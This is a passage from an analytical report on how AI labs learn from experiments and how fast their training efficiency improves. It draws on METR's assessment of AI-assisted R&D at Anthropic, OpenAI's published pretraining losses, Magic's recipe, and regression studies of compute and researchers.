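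Some of the overall improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents, since The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed. A success rate near 50% is also too low for much unsupervised work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, even after allowing for unclear or impossible assignments. For Google's agents, the figure is about 9 minutes.

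A low success rate matters less when a program can check the results. About 97% of Karpathy's first 700 autoresearch experiments brought no improvement, but each failure took only five minutes of computing. A mistake in the code that runs a finished model, however, may not show up in any single score, so an engineer has to look for it. Agents can therefore multiply the number of routine experiments well before they can take over a whole research project.

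AI agents have also begun to contribute ideas. When OpenAI's researchers named the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, they credited all of them to people. Pretraining researchers said Codex had helped produce some key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. They still complained about the agents' judgment, but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Prime Intellect found in May that agents couldn't come up with useful new methods, but that finding may already be out of date.

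None of these figures shows how much faster OpenAI's models are improving, although METR concluded in November that AI assistance had probably sped up progress at Anthropic. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's supply of compute had also grown substantially.

### Who gains from cheap experiments

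Small teams can use these methods. Anyone can run the speedrun's code, and a class of students set one of its records. Prime Intellect's 14,000 GPU-hours would have cost about $42,000 at $3 an hour, and were about 0.35% of what Reflection used to pretrain Beam. If most of the available gains come from fixing settings and adopting published ideas, agents could help a small lab cheaply remove much of its disadvantage.

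But cheap labor makes compute more important. Suppose two labs have equal staff and one has ten times the compute. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research and labor one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, the lab with more compute has 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, times the research input. If agents could do all the work and both labs had enough of them, compute would be the only limit, and that lab's advantage would rise to 10 times.

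The leading labs also have better access to agents because, as The Rundown AI points out, they can use their own models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth about $2,400 a day at list prices in October, or around $600,000 over 250 working days. Few academic groups could pay that for every researcher. iXBT reports a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. The answers are hypothetical, but they suggest researchers value agents highly even compared with chips.

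Extra compute helps less when experiments must run one after another, as in autoresearch, where each success becomes the starting point for the next attempt. Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs beat the human record by only 2%, and human contestants had been publishing new methods throughout.

A larger lab has more of an advantage in deciding which discoveries to trust than in making them. Any lab with a few GPUs can use agents to find hundreds of promising changes by experimenting on a tiny model. But Reflection found trial runs of little use below a certain model size, and the speedrun model is only a quarter of that size. A lab therefore still needs the compute to repeat the promising experiments on larger models.

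## Successive model generations at a single lab

A lab almost never trains the same large model twice, whereas speedrun contestants can repeat the same experiment thousands of times. Each new generation comes with new chips, more data, more staff and often a different goal, so its improvement reflects these changes as well as what the lab learned. The closest thing to a test that isolates the effect of learning dates from 2019, when OpenAI retrained a finished system from scratch using its final code and settings.

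### OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. It learned by reinforcement learning, mostly from games against itself, and in April 2019 it became the first AI system to defeat the world champions at an esports game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it was trained over ten months. During that time the game changed, and the engineers enlarged the network, showed it more of the game and gave it more possible actions. They used a technique they called surgery to move the trained weights into the altered network so that it played about as well as before, instead of starting over each time.

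After the victory, they trained a second system, called Rerun, from random weights. It used the final versions of the game, network and code from the start of training.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Training compute | About 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP | About 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

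Rerun used a fifth of the compute and played much better, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 5. It was still improving when the engineers stopped training.

Some of this gain came from better hyperparameters. The engineers had experimented with settings throughout the original run. *Paper 37* (kiiiiii123, 2020), a set of notes on the paper's appendix, lists the only four settings they changed during Rerun: the learning rate, a setting that encourages the system to try varied actions, how much each hero shares its teammates' rewards, and how far into the future rewards count.

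But the factor of 5 overstates what OpenAI had learned about training. The original system spent much of its compute on older versions of the game and smaller networks. A team that had the final game and network from the start could have avoided that waste without knowing anything more about how to train. The old weights also seem to have limited OpenAI Five, which plateaued at a lower skill level than Rerun reached. Similarly, a fresh model eventually overtook the converted 1-billion-parameter language model.

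Surgery was still worthwhile during the project. The engineers made about twenty major changes, and Berner and colleagues calculate that retraining for two months after each one would have taken 40 months. They concede that they would probably have made fewer changes if each had required retraining.

Learning these lessons also took a lot of compute. OpenAI used 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP on the first system and saved 5.4 × 10^22 on the second, so it would have had to train the same system once more to save as much compute as the first had used. Labs seldom retrain the same system, so they benefit from a run mainly when its lessons help with a different model.

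OpenAI's staff made a rougher estimate of the same kind in April 2025, in a recorded conversation about GPT-4.5. Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought five to ten people could probably do it. The original GPT-4 report lists hundreds of contributors, although many worked on things other than training. Paino based his estimate on GPT-4o, a model of GPT-4's caliber that OpenAI had trained with far fewer people, using methods from the GPT-4.5 project.

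Paino was estimating staff, not compute, and some of the saving would come from better chips and software. His colleague Daniel Selsam added that just knowing something is possible helps a great deal. Every lab gains that kind of knowledge as soon as one of them succeeds.

### Magic's recipe

Magic is a small AI company that wants to build models for coding and for automating AI research. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes about two years of its progress. In late 2024, Magic trained a small model designed to read very long documents. The company says its first attempts at larger models "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways," so the engineers decided to make training stable before anything else. They fixed bugs, worked out how hyperparameters should change with scale, and got low-precision arithmetic to train models as well as 32-bit arithmetic did.

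They looked for ways to save compute only after that. They began with a few big ideas, but most of the progress came from tens of smaller changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, whose gains multiplied. Like Karpathy's agents, they used NanoGPT speedruns to test ideas quickly, but many changes that helped tiny models did nothing for large ones. They also found that they could remove some standard language-model features without hurting performance at scale.

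Magic says the resulting recipe is more than ten times as efficient as those of the leading open models. If 30 changes had multiplied to a tenfold gain, each would have contributed about 8% on average. That is close to the 5% that Reflection's engineers treated as noise, so a company would have to test carefully to find that many. The 8% figure is only illustrative, because Magic compares its recipe with those of other companies, not with its own from 2024. Its engineers may have needed a much larger gain just to match published methods.

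Magic trained models at four scales, from about 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, and fitted a scaling law to their losses. For each open model, it used this fit to estimate how much training compute its own models would need to reach the same loss, then compared that with the compute used to train the open model. Because models divide text into tokens differently, their losses per token are hard to compare, so Magic measured loss in bits per byte of the original text.

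| Held-out text | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29 times | 48 times | 31 times | 47 times |
| Recent research papers | 24 times | 45 times | 41 times | 35 times |
| Reasoning on private mathematics problems | 72 times | 127 times | 58 times | 15 times |

The private code came from Magic and from startups whose code it had bought. The research papers were recent and had few citations. The mathematical reasoning consisted of correct solutions written by a newer model, Kimi K3. Magic removed any document that shared 96 consecutive characters with its training data or resembled that data too closely.

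These multiples are very sensitive to small differences in loss. On private code, Magic's model at the 10^23 scale scored 0.202 bits per byte, the same as DeepSeek-V4 Pro, and the next model, with ten times the compute, scored 0.194. In that range, tenfold compute lowered loss by only 4%, so an error of 1% in a competitor's loss would change the multiple by a factor of about 1.8. Magic found faults in some of the software for running the open models and asked another company, Fireworks, to check the results. It also used different programs to extract the text of its test documents and its training data, since models can learn a program's quirks.

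The multiples also vary by subject. Compared with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Magic's recipe was 120 times as efficient on computer science papers and 21 times as efficient on mathematics papers. An optimizer or architecture change would probably help with both, so the difference suggests that much of the computer science gain came from choosing data to suit Magic's goals.

Magic tested its recipe on 167 domains and says it deliberately neglected some of them, such as local news, sports and facts about notable people. A general-purpose lab couldn't neglect these domains as freely, so it would have to give up some of Magic's gain on code.

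The comparison also favors Magic in two other ways. First, developers who train a model far beyond the Chinchilla balance need more compute to reach a given loss, which makes their recipe look inefficient. Second, the open models in the comparison are not the best available. Magic estimates that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Dividing Magic's lead over Kimi K2 by these gains gives a lead of 12 to 23 times over Kimi K3 and 9 to 18 times over Muse Spark.

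Even so, a factor of about ten would be a large gain for a company that matched DeepSeek-V4 Pro with a training run costing about $500,000. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and its loss was lower than any open model's. The gains from Magic's many small changes therefore didn't disappear in a run about half the size of Beam's pretraining. The models hadn't been through post-training, so the results measure how well they predict text, not how well they work as coding agents.

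### OpenAI's loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6

The largest labs had kept this kind of measurement secret until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki describes the loss as the main way the company has tracked its progress. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

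GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. These correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.5, far lower than the speedrun's 27, because code is much easier to predict than web pages. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through OpenAI's graph, found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. According to Pachocki, models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

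OpenAI may still have learned about pretraining during the three years when loss stayed flat. GPT-4o was faster than GPT-4 and much cheaper to use. If it also took less compute to train, reaching the same loss was an improvement in efficiency. A graph of loss by model can't show that improvement, so OpenAI would also have to publish the training compute for each model.

The flat stretch may also be partly due to how the loss was measured. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model equally good at predicting the underlying text would have a 5% higher loss. A loss of 0.904 would then correspond to 0.861 with the old tokenizer, and much of the flat stretch would become a steady improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested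 that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

The fall in 2026, from about 0.90 to 0.76, is too large to dismiss as noise, though. It cuts the loss by 16%, which on Magic's curve for private code would take at least 50 times as much compute with an unchanged recipe. The comparison is very rough because the two companies used different code and different units, but OpenAI's total spending on compute had been growing only about 3.7-fold a year. Either the recipe improved a great deal, or OpenAI had been training much smaller models than it could afford and then stopped.

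OpenAI's explanation doesn't settle which. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a footnote in which the company attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. Investment in research would produce accumulated lessons, but OpenAI doesn't separate it from investment in compute. OpenAI also says in the footnote that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

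### Models with equal loss and different abilities

Anthropic responded on December 4, 2026, when co-founder Jared Kaplan published losses for its Claude models alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table gives the figures from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on Kaplan's analysis.

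| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning models scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their loss was almost the same. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the group but scored 12 points below o3. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning makes a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

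The models with equal losses are close to a controlled comparison. Pretraining was about equally good in each case, perhaps because the developers reused the same pretrained model, so the rise in ability must have come from later stages rather than from anything Anthropic and OpenAI learned about pretraining between those releases.

When OpenAI released o3, it said it had increased reinforcement learning compute by another factor of ten. Its researchers had also learned from o1 how to build better tasks and graders. o3's scores reflect both changes, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how o3 would have scored with o1's compute, or how o1 would have scored with o3's methods.

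Pretraining loss can miss most of a lab's progress. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Benchmark scores reflect the combined effects of every training stage, so they don't show which one improved.

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and many used far less. That limit is about 30 times the compute used to pretrain Beam. This disclosure doesn't show how fast Anthropic's compute was growing, which an outside organization had examined a month earlier.

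### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. It spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute and headcount, and about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz quotes long passages of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

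METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The most important public evidence is the AECI score, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

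An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic finished training these three models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A study of only public models would have missed some of the acceleration.

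The result depends on several choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

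METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Training compute could still have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much to progress as before. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growth in training compute, and the rate of progress then doubled while compute's contribution stayed the same, everything else must have contributed three times as much as before.

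The finding also doesn't rule out a larger role for experiment compute. METR found no sign that experiment compute would hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it also wrote that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it saw more data.

### How much credit AI assistance deserves

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace doubled, that share would imply a rise of about 20% without AI assistance. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

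Anthropic's staff thought AI helped them far more than that. In informal polls, people using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity doesn't translate directly into the company's progress.

The two figures are compatible, because a very large effect on individual researchers can produce only a modest effect on the company. If labor has a one-third weight in research, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, making every researcher 12 times as productive would multiply the total research input by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. If returns to that input diminish, so that λ is 0.5, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast. The polls are too unreliable, however, for this consistency to count as confirmation.

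Others had offered different explanations for an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores, which came with Claude Mythos Preview. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch index and was catching up, or that it had increased training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that Anthropic attributed the jump to human efforts but wouldn't give details.

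METR's access to internal data makes the compute explanation less likely for the year as a whole. The catching-up explanation is harder to dismiss, because METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. That would make later progress look fast by comparison. The lower figure for all developers also fits this explanation.

The spread of reasoning models may also have contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress across the industry had sped up on three of four measures, and that reasoning models had jumped ahead of other models and then kept improving two to three times as fast. A lab that adopted them late would show an acceleration even if it had not become better at research. METR's index also favors tasks whose answers are easy to check, and reinforcement learning works best on those tasks.

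Partly to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't weigh these explanations properly. METR says this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

### Separating lessons from other causes

In the two-lab model, efficiency grows at a rate of k · E^λ / A^β, where E is research input and A is the efficiency a lab has already reached. Suppose a lab's efficiency triples in one year and grows ninefold in the next, so its logarithmic growth rate doubles. If λ is 0.5 and earlier progress doesn't make new ideas harder to find (β = 0), a fourfold increase in research input explains the whole acceleration. A lab could achieve that increase in about a year if its research input grew as fast as OpenAI's compute spending once did.

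If β is 1, the lab's threefold gain in the first year has cut its growth rate to a third, and it would need 36 times the research input to double its original rate. If the input grew only fourfold and the rate still doubled, something else must have helped, such as lessons that made later research easier. Both cases produce the same record of efficiency. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know β and the growth of every input, including staff, experiment compute and ideas from outside the lab.

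When a lab hires experienced people, improvements that come from knowledge they acquired elsewhere will also look like learning from the lab's own runs. METR had data on headcount and on which employees had contributed which improvements, but those data aren't public.

AI assistance is difficult to classify. Anthropic's researchers work with models that Anthropic trained, so the help they get comes from earlier runs. If each model speeds up work on the next, this is the kind of compounding advantage that the economic models describe. But competitors can pay to use the released models and get some of the same help without training anything, so only the help from unreleased models is exclusive to the lab.

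A lab could separate some of these causes by experiment. It could train its recipe from two years ago at several scales on current hardware and compare the resulting curve with that of its current recipe, as Magic did with other companies' models. This would remove the effect of training compute. Running both recipes on old and new data, as Patel and Han did with public recipes, would separate the effect of the data from that of the recipe. The small runs would be cheap, but they could miss gains that appear only at large scale.

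The comparison would measure how much the recipe had improved, but not who or what improved it. To learn that, a lab would have to vary the research process, for example by randomly choosing which projects may use its newest internal model. The estimate would be imperfect because projects that share code and results would affect each other, but it would still be better evidence than a poll of the researchers.

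## Comparisons between labs: does more experimentation bring faster gains?

Comparing labs that experiment different amounts could help show whether more experimentation brings faster gains. A single lab's history can't show how fast it would have improved with fewer experiments. Researchers would need to know how much each lab experiments, how efficiently it trains models, and how fast that efficiency improves. Public sources give rough figures for the first two but almost none for the third.

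### What labs spend on experiments

The best public figures cover three companies. The OpenAI figure is an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu used these disclosures to estimate how much of that spending went to final training runs.

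| Company | Research compute spending in a year | Share spent on final runs | Other research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The two Chinese companies reported their total spending but not the cost of each model. Denain and Wu therefore took the training compute of the released models from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars:

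cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 1.1 million GPU-hours and cost about $2.2 million. But they thought pretraining utilization could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 35%, and the price from $1.50 to $3 an hour. The same run could then cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They drew values at random 50,000 times to see how such uncertainties affected the totals.

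MiniMax's final-run share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's disclosed total covers only computing services it bought from others, so its true spending may be higher and its final-run share lower.

Some of the remaining money paid for synthetic data and for models the companies never released, rather than for experiments. Chips also sit idle more often during research than during a final run. If OpenAI's other research used its chips half as efficiently as its final runs, the ratio of 9.4 to 1 in dollars would be 4.7 to 1 in FLOP.

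Anthropic's IPO filing shows much larger sums but doesn't separate final training runs from experiments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. That is about 40 times what MiniMax spent on research compute in a full year. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter alone, and that its spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

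More detail on how labs use compute may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to track. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives an early figure, reporting that 6% of research compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026. The share of compute that goes to final training runs, published every year, would be far more useful for studying how labs learn.

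Spending alone is a poor predictor of results. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill tripled to $7.33 billion in 2025, which implies about $2.4 billion in 2024. OpenAI spent twice that on research compute alone in 2024. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes You as believing that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. This is one person's impression of one skill, and a fair comparison needs many models and a common measure of efficiency.

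### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made the largest comparison of this kind. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b · log₁₀(C) + period + company + remainder

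y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50% and 1 at 73%. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The company term is the "secret sauce", a fixed advantage or disadvantage for each of ten major developers and for three groups of smaller ones. The remainder is specific to each model.

The estimate of b was 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing any other term by b converts it into compute. For example, the period term rose by 0.69 between the first and last periods, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so a developer in the first period needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last to get the same score. The whole gain had appeared by the second period, and the estimate for the third was slightly lower.

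Mertens and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores each term explains. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32%, company effects 14% and shared progress about 7%, leaving 47% unexplained by these three terms. They summarize the company share as 14% to 18%, although it reached 34% in one of the smaller samples they tried.

The estimated differences between companies are large but imprecise. By these estimates, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, OpenAI about 10 times and Microsoft about 60 times. OpenAI's 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 550 times, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was more efficient than a typical small developer. The ranking also depends on which models are in the sample. Microsoft comes out about six times as efficient as OpenAI across all models, but among the larger models from major developers, OpenAI comes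 out about three times as efficient as Microsoft.

A company can also look efficient because of compute that the study doesn't count. Mertens and colleagues include "teacher models" among the possible ingredients of secret sauce. If a company trains a small model on the outputs of a large teacher model, the small model's compute doesn't include the compute used for the teacher.

At the frontier, compute mattered much more than company effects. The study attributes to compute 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The table breaks down the improvement between these two models and also compares the first model to score at least 15% with the smallest model that did so later.

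| Source of the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Extra compute accounts for more than all of the improvement at the frontier, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for a model of its size. For small models, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, and company effects contributed about as much as shared progress.

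The frontier result relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is probably too high. You told Transformer that even a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute as the study assumes, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1, which would still be most of the improvement.

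The choice of models matters more, because the data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. The study had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Their 80% to 90% range for compute's share therefore describes a period when labs improved their best models mainly by making them bigger.

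### What a fixed company effect leaves out

The company term measures each developer's average advantage over two and a half years, so it can't show whether the advantage grew. Suppose one lab is always three times as efficient as its competitors, while another starts level with them and steadily improves until it is nine times as efficient. Both labs have the same average advantage on a logarithmic scale, so the regression would give them the same company effect, even though only the second lab's advantage grew.

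The second lab's progress would be counted in the remainder. Its first models would look a third as efficient as its average, and its last models three times as efficient. Some of the variation within companies could therefore come from learning.

That variation is wide. After removing the company and period effects, Mertens and colleagues pooled the models of all ten major developers and found that a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a mathematics test, the gap was 186-fold. Learning is only one possible cause. Developers also tune some models for particular tests, and errors in the compute estimates add to the spread.

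Mertens and colleagues had too few models to estimate how each company's effect changed over time. Ten companies and three periods would require 30 estimates from 122 models, or about four models per estimate.

Even changing company effects wouldn't show that experiments caused the change. Taking logarithms of the growth equation in the two-lab model gives a more direct regression:

ln g = ln k + λ · ln E − β · ln A

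A researcher would measure each lab's efficiency A every year, calculate its percentage growth g, and compare that growth with the lab's experiment compute E and the efficiency it had already reached. An estimate of λ above zero would mean that labs that experiment more improve faster. The estimates of λ and β together would indicate whether a lead tends to level off or keep growing.

The public data are far too limited for this regression. Denain and Wu's figures separate final runs from other research at only three companies, for about one year each. The regression would also have to account for what labs learn from each other. Investors give more money to labs that are already improving quickly, so g and E could rise together even if experiments had no effect. To avoid this problem, researchers would need changes in compute that are unrelated to a lab's skill, such as a late delivery of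 chips or a sudden export ban.

### The compute behind published innovations

Another approach is to start with successful ideas and add up the experiments behind them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, it adds up the compute for every model trained in the original paper.

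Total compute varied widely. The Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the paper on FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, used about 6 × 10^20. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute. Most of these carry out the same calculation more efficiently, so their inventors didn't need to train a model to show that the results were as good. They still needed many chips, though: the paper on ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across GPUs, used hardware about as powerful as 50 H100s.

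Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible with limited compute. About half needed no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, which contestants use in the NanoGPT speedrun. So a lab doesn't need a large compute budget to find many of the ideas in a modern model.

Large experiments didn't reliably produce large gains either. The paper that introduced RMSNorm used more than three times as much compute as the Transformer paper. In the MIT experiments on small models, RMSNorm gave a gain of 1.09, while replacing an LSTM with an early Transformer gave a gain of about 6. Barnett counts the two innovations equally and suggests that future work compare the compute used to develop an innovation with its compute-equivalent gain.

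The FLOP used to develop each innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that took negligible compute. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, a third of what Reflection used to pretrain Beam. The growth could mean that good ideas are getting harder to find, or that researchers use larger models because they have more chips. Barnett found that papers with more hardware also used more FLOP, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

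The catalog contains only successes, so it can't show how much labs gain from their experiments. If nine similar projects failed for every one that worked, a lab would have to run ten to get one innovation, and a tight limit on compute would exclude more ideas than Barnett's figures suggest. The catalog also leaves out later tests at larger scale, which can use more compute than the original research, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, so the published totals may exceed what the discoveries required.

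### Can researchers replace compute?

A lab with few chips might make up for them with more or better researchers, who could design experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this formula for a lab's research input:

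F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, H is the number of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, researchers can replace compute fairly easily. When σ is below 1, a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ · H^(1−γ), the version used in the earlier estimates, where compute had two-thirds of the weight.

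Whether a small lab can make up for having less compute by hiring more researchers depends heavily on σ. Suppose the lab has a tenth of a rival's compute and γ is two-thirds. If σ is 2.58, it needs 4.5 times as many researchers as its rival to match the rival's research input. If σ is 1, it needs 100 times as many, and if σ is 0.5, no number of researchers is enough.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by measuring how much labs increased their compute per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute. A lab that can easily replace people with chips should increase it a lot. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab uses about six times as much compute per person.

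They then tried a second version, because a given amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments as models grow. This version counts how many experiments a lab can run near the size of its final models, rather than how much compute it has. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers can't substitute for such experiments at all.

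The answers differ because compute has become cheaper while large experiments have become more expensive. If the price of compute halves and the size of a final run grows fourfold, an experiment at the new size costs twice as much as before. Suppose a lab then spends a larger share of its budget on compute. In the first version, the lab is buying more of something whose price has fallen, so compute and researchers look interchangeable. In the second, the price has risen and the lab is spending more anyway, so compute looks like something it can't do without.

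The second version also has a serious problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a lab could run is the ratio of research compute to training compute, so this assumption makes it the same for every lab in every year, leaving the regression no variation to use. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

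Wu's later work with Denain suggests that the ratio may be far off. They estimate that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs in 2024, rather than a third as much, though the earlier report may have counted more than final runs as "training". An error in the ratio would affect σ only if the ratio changed over the decade.

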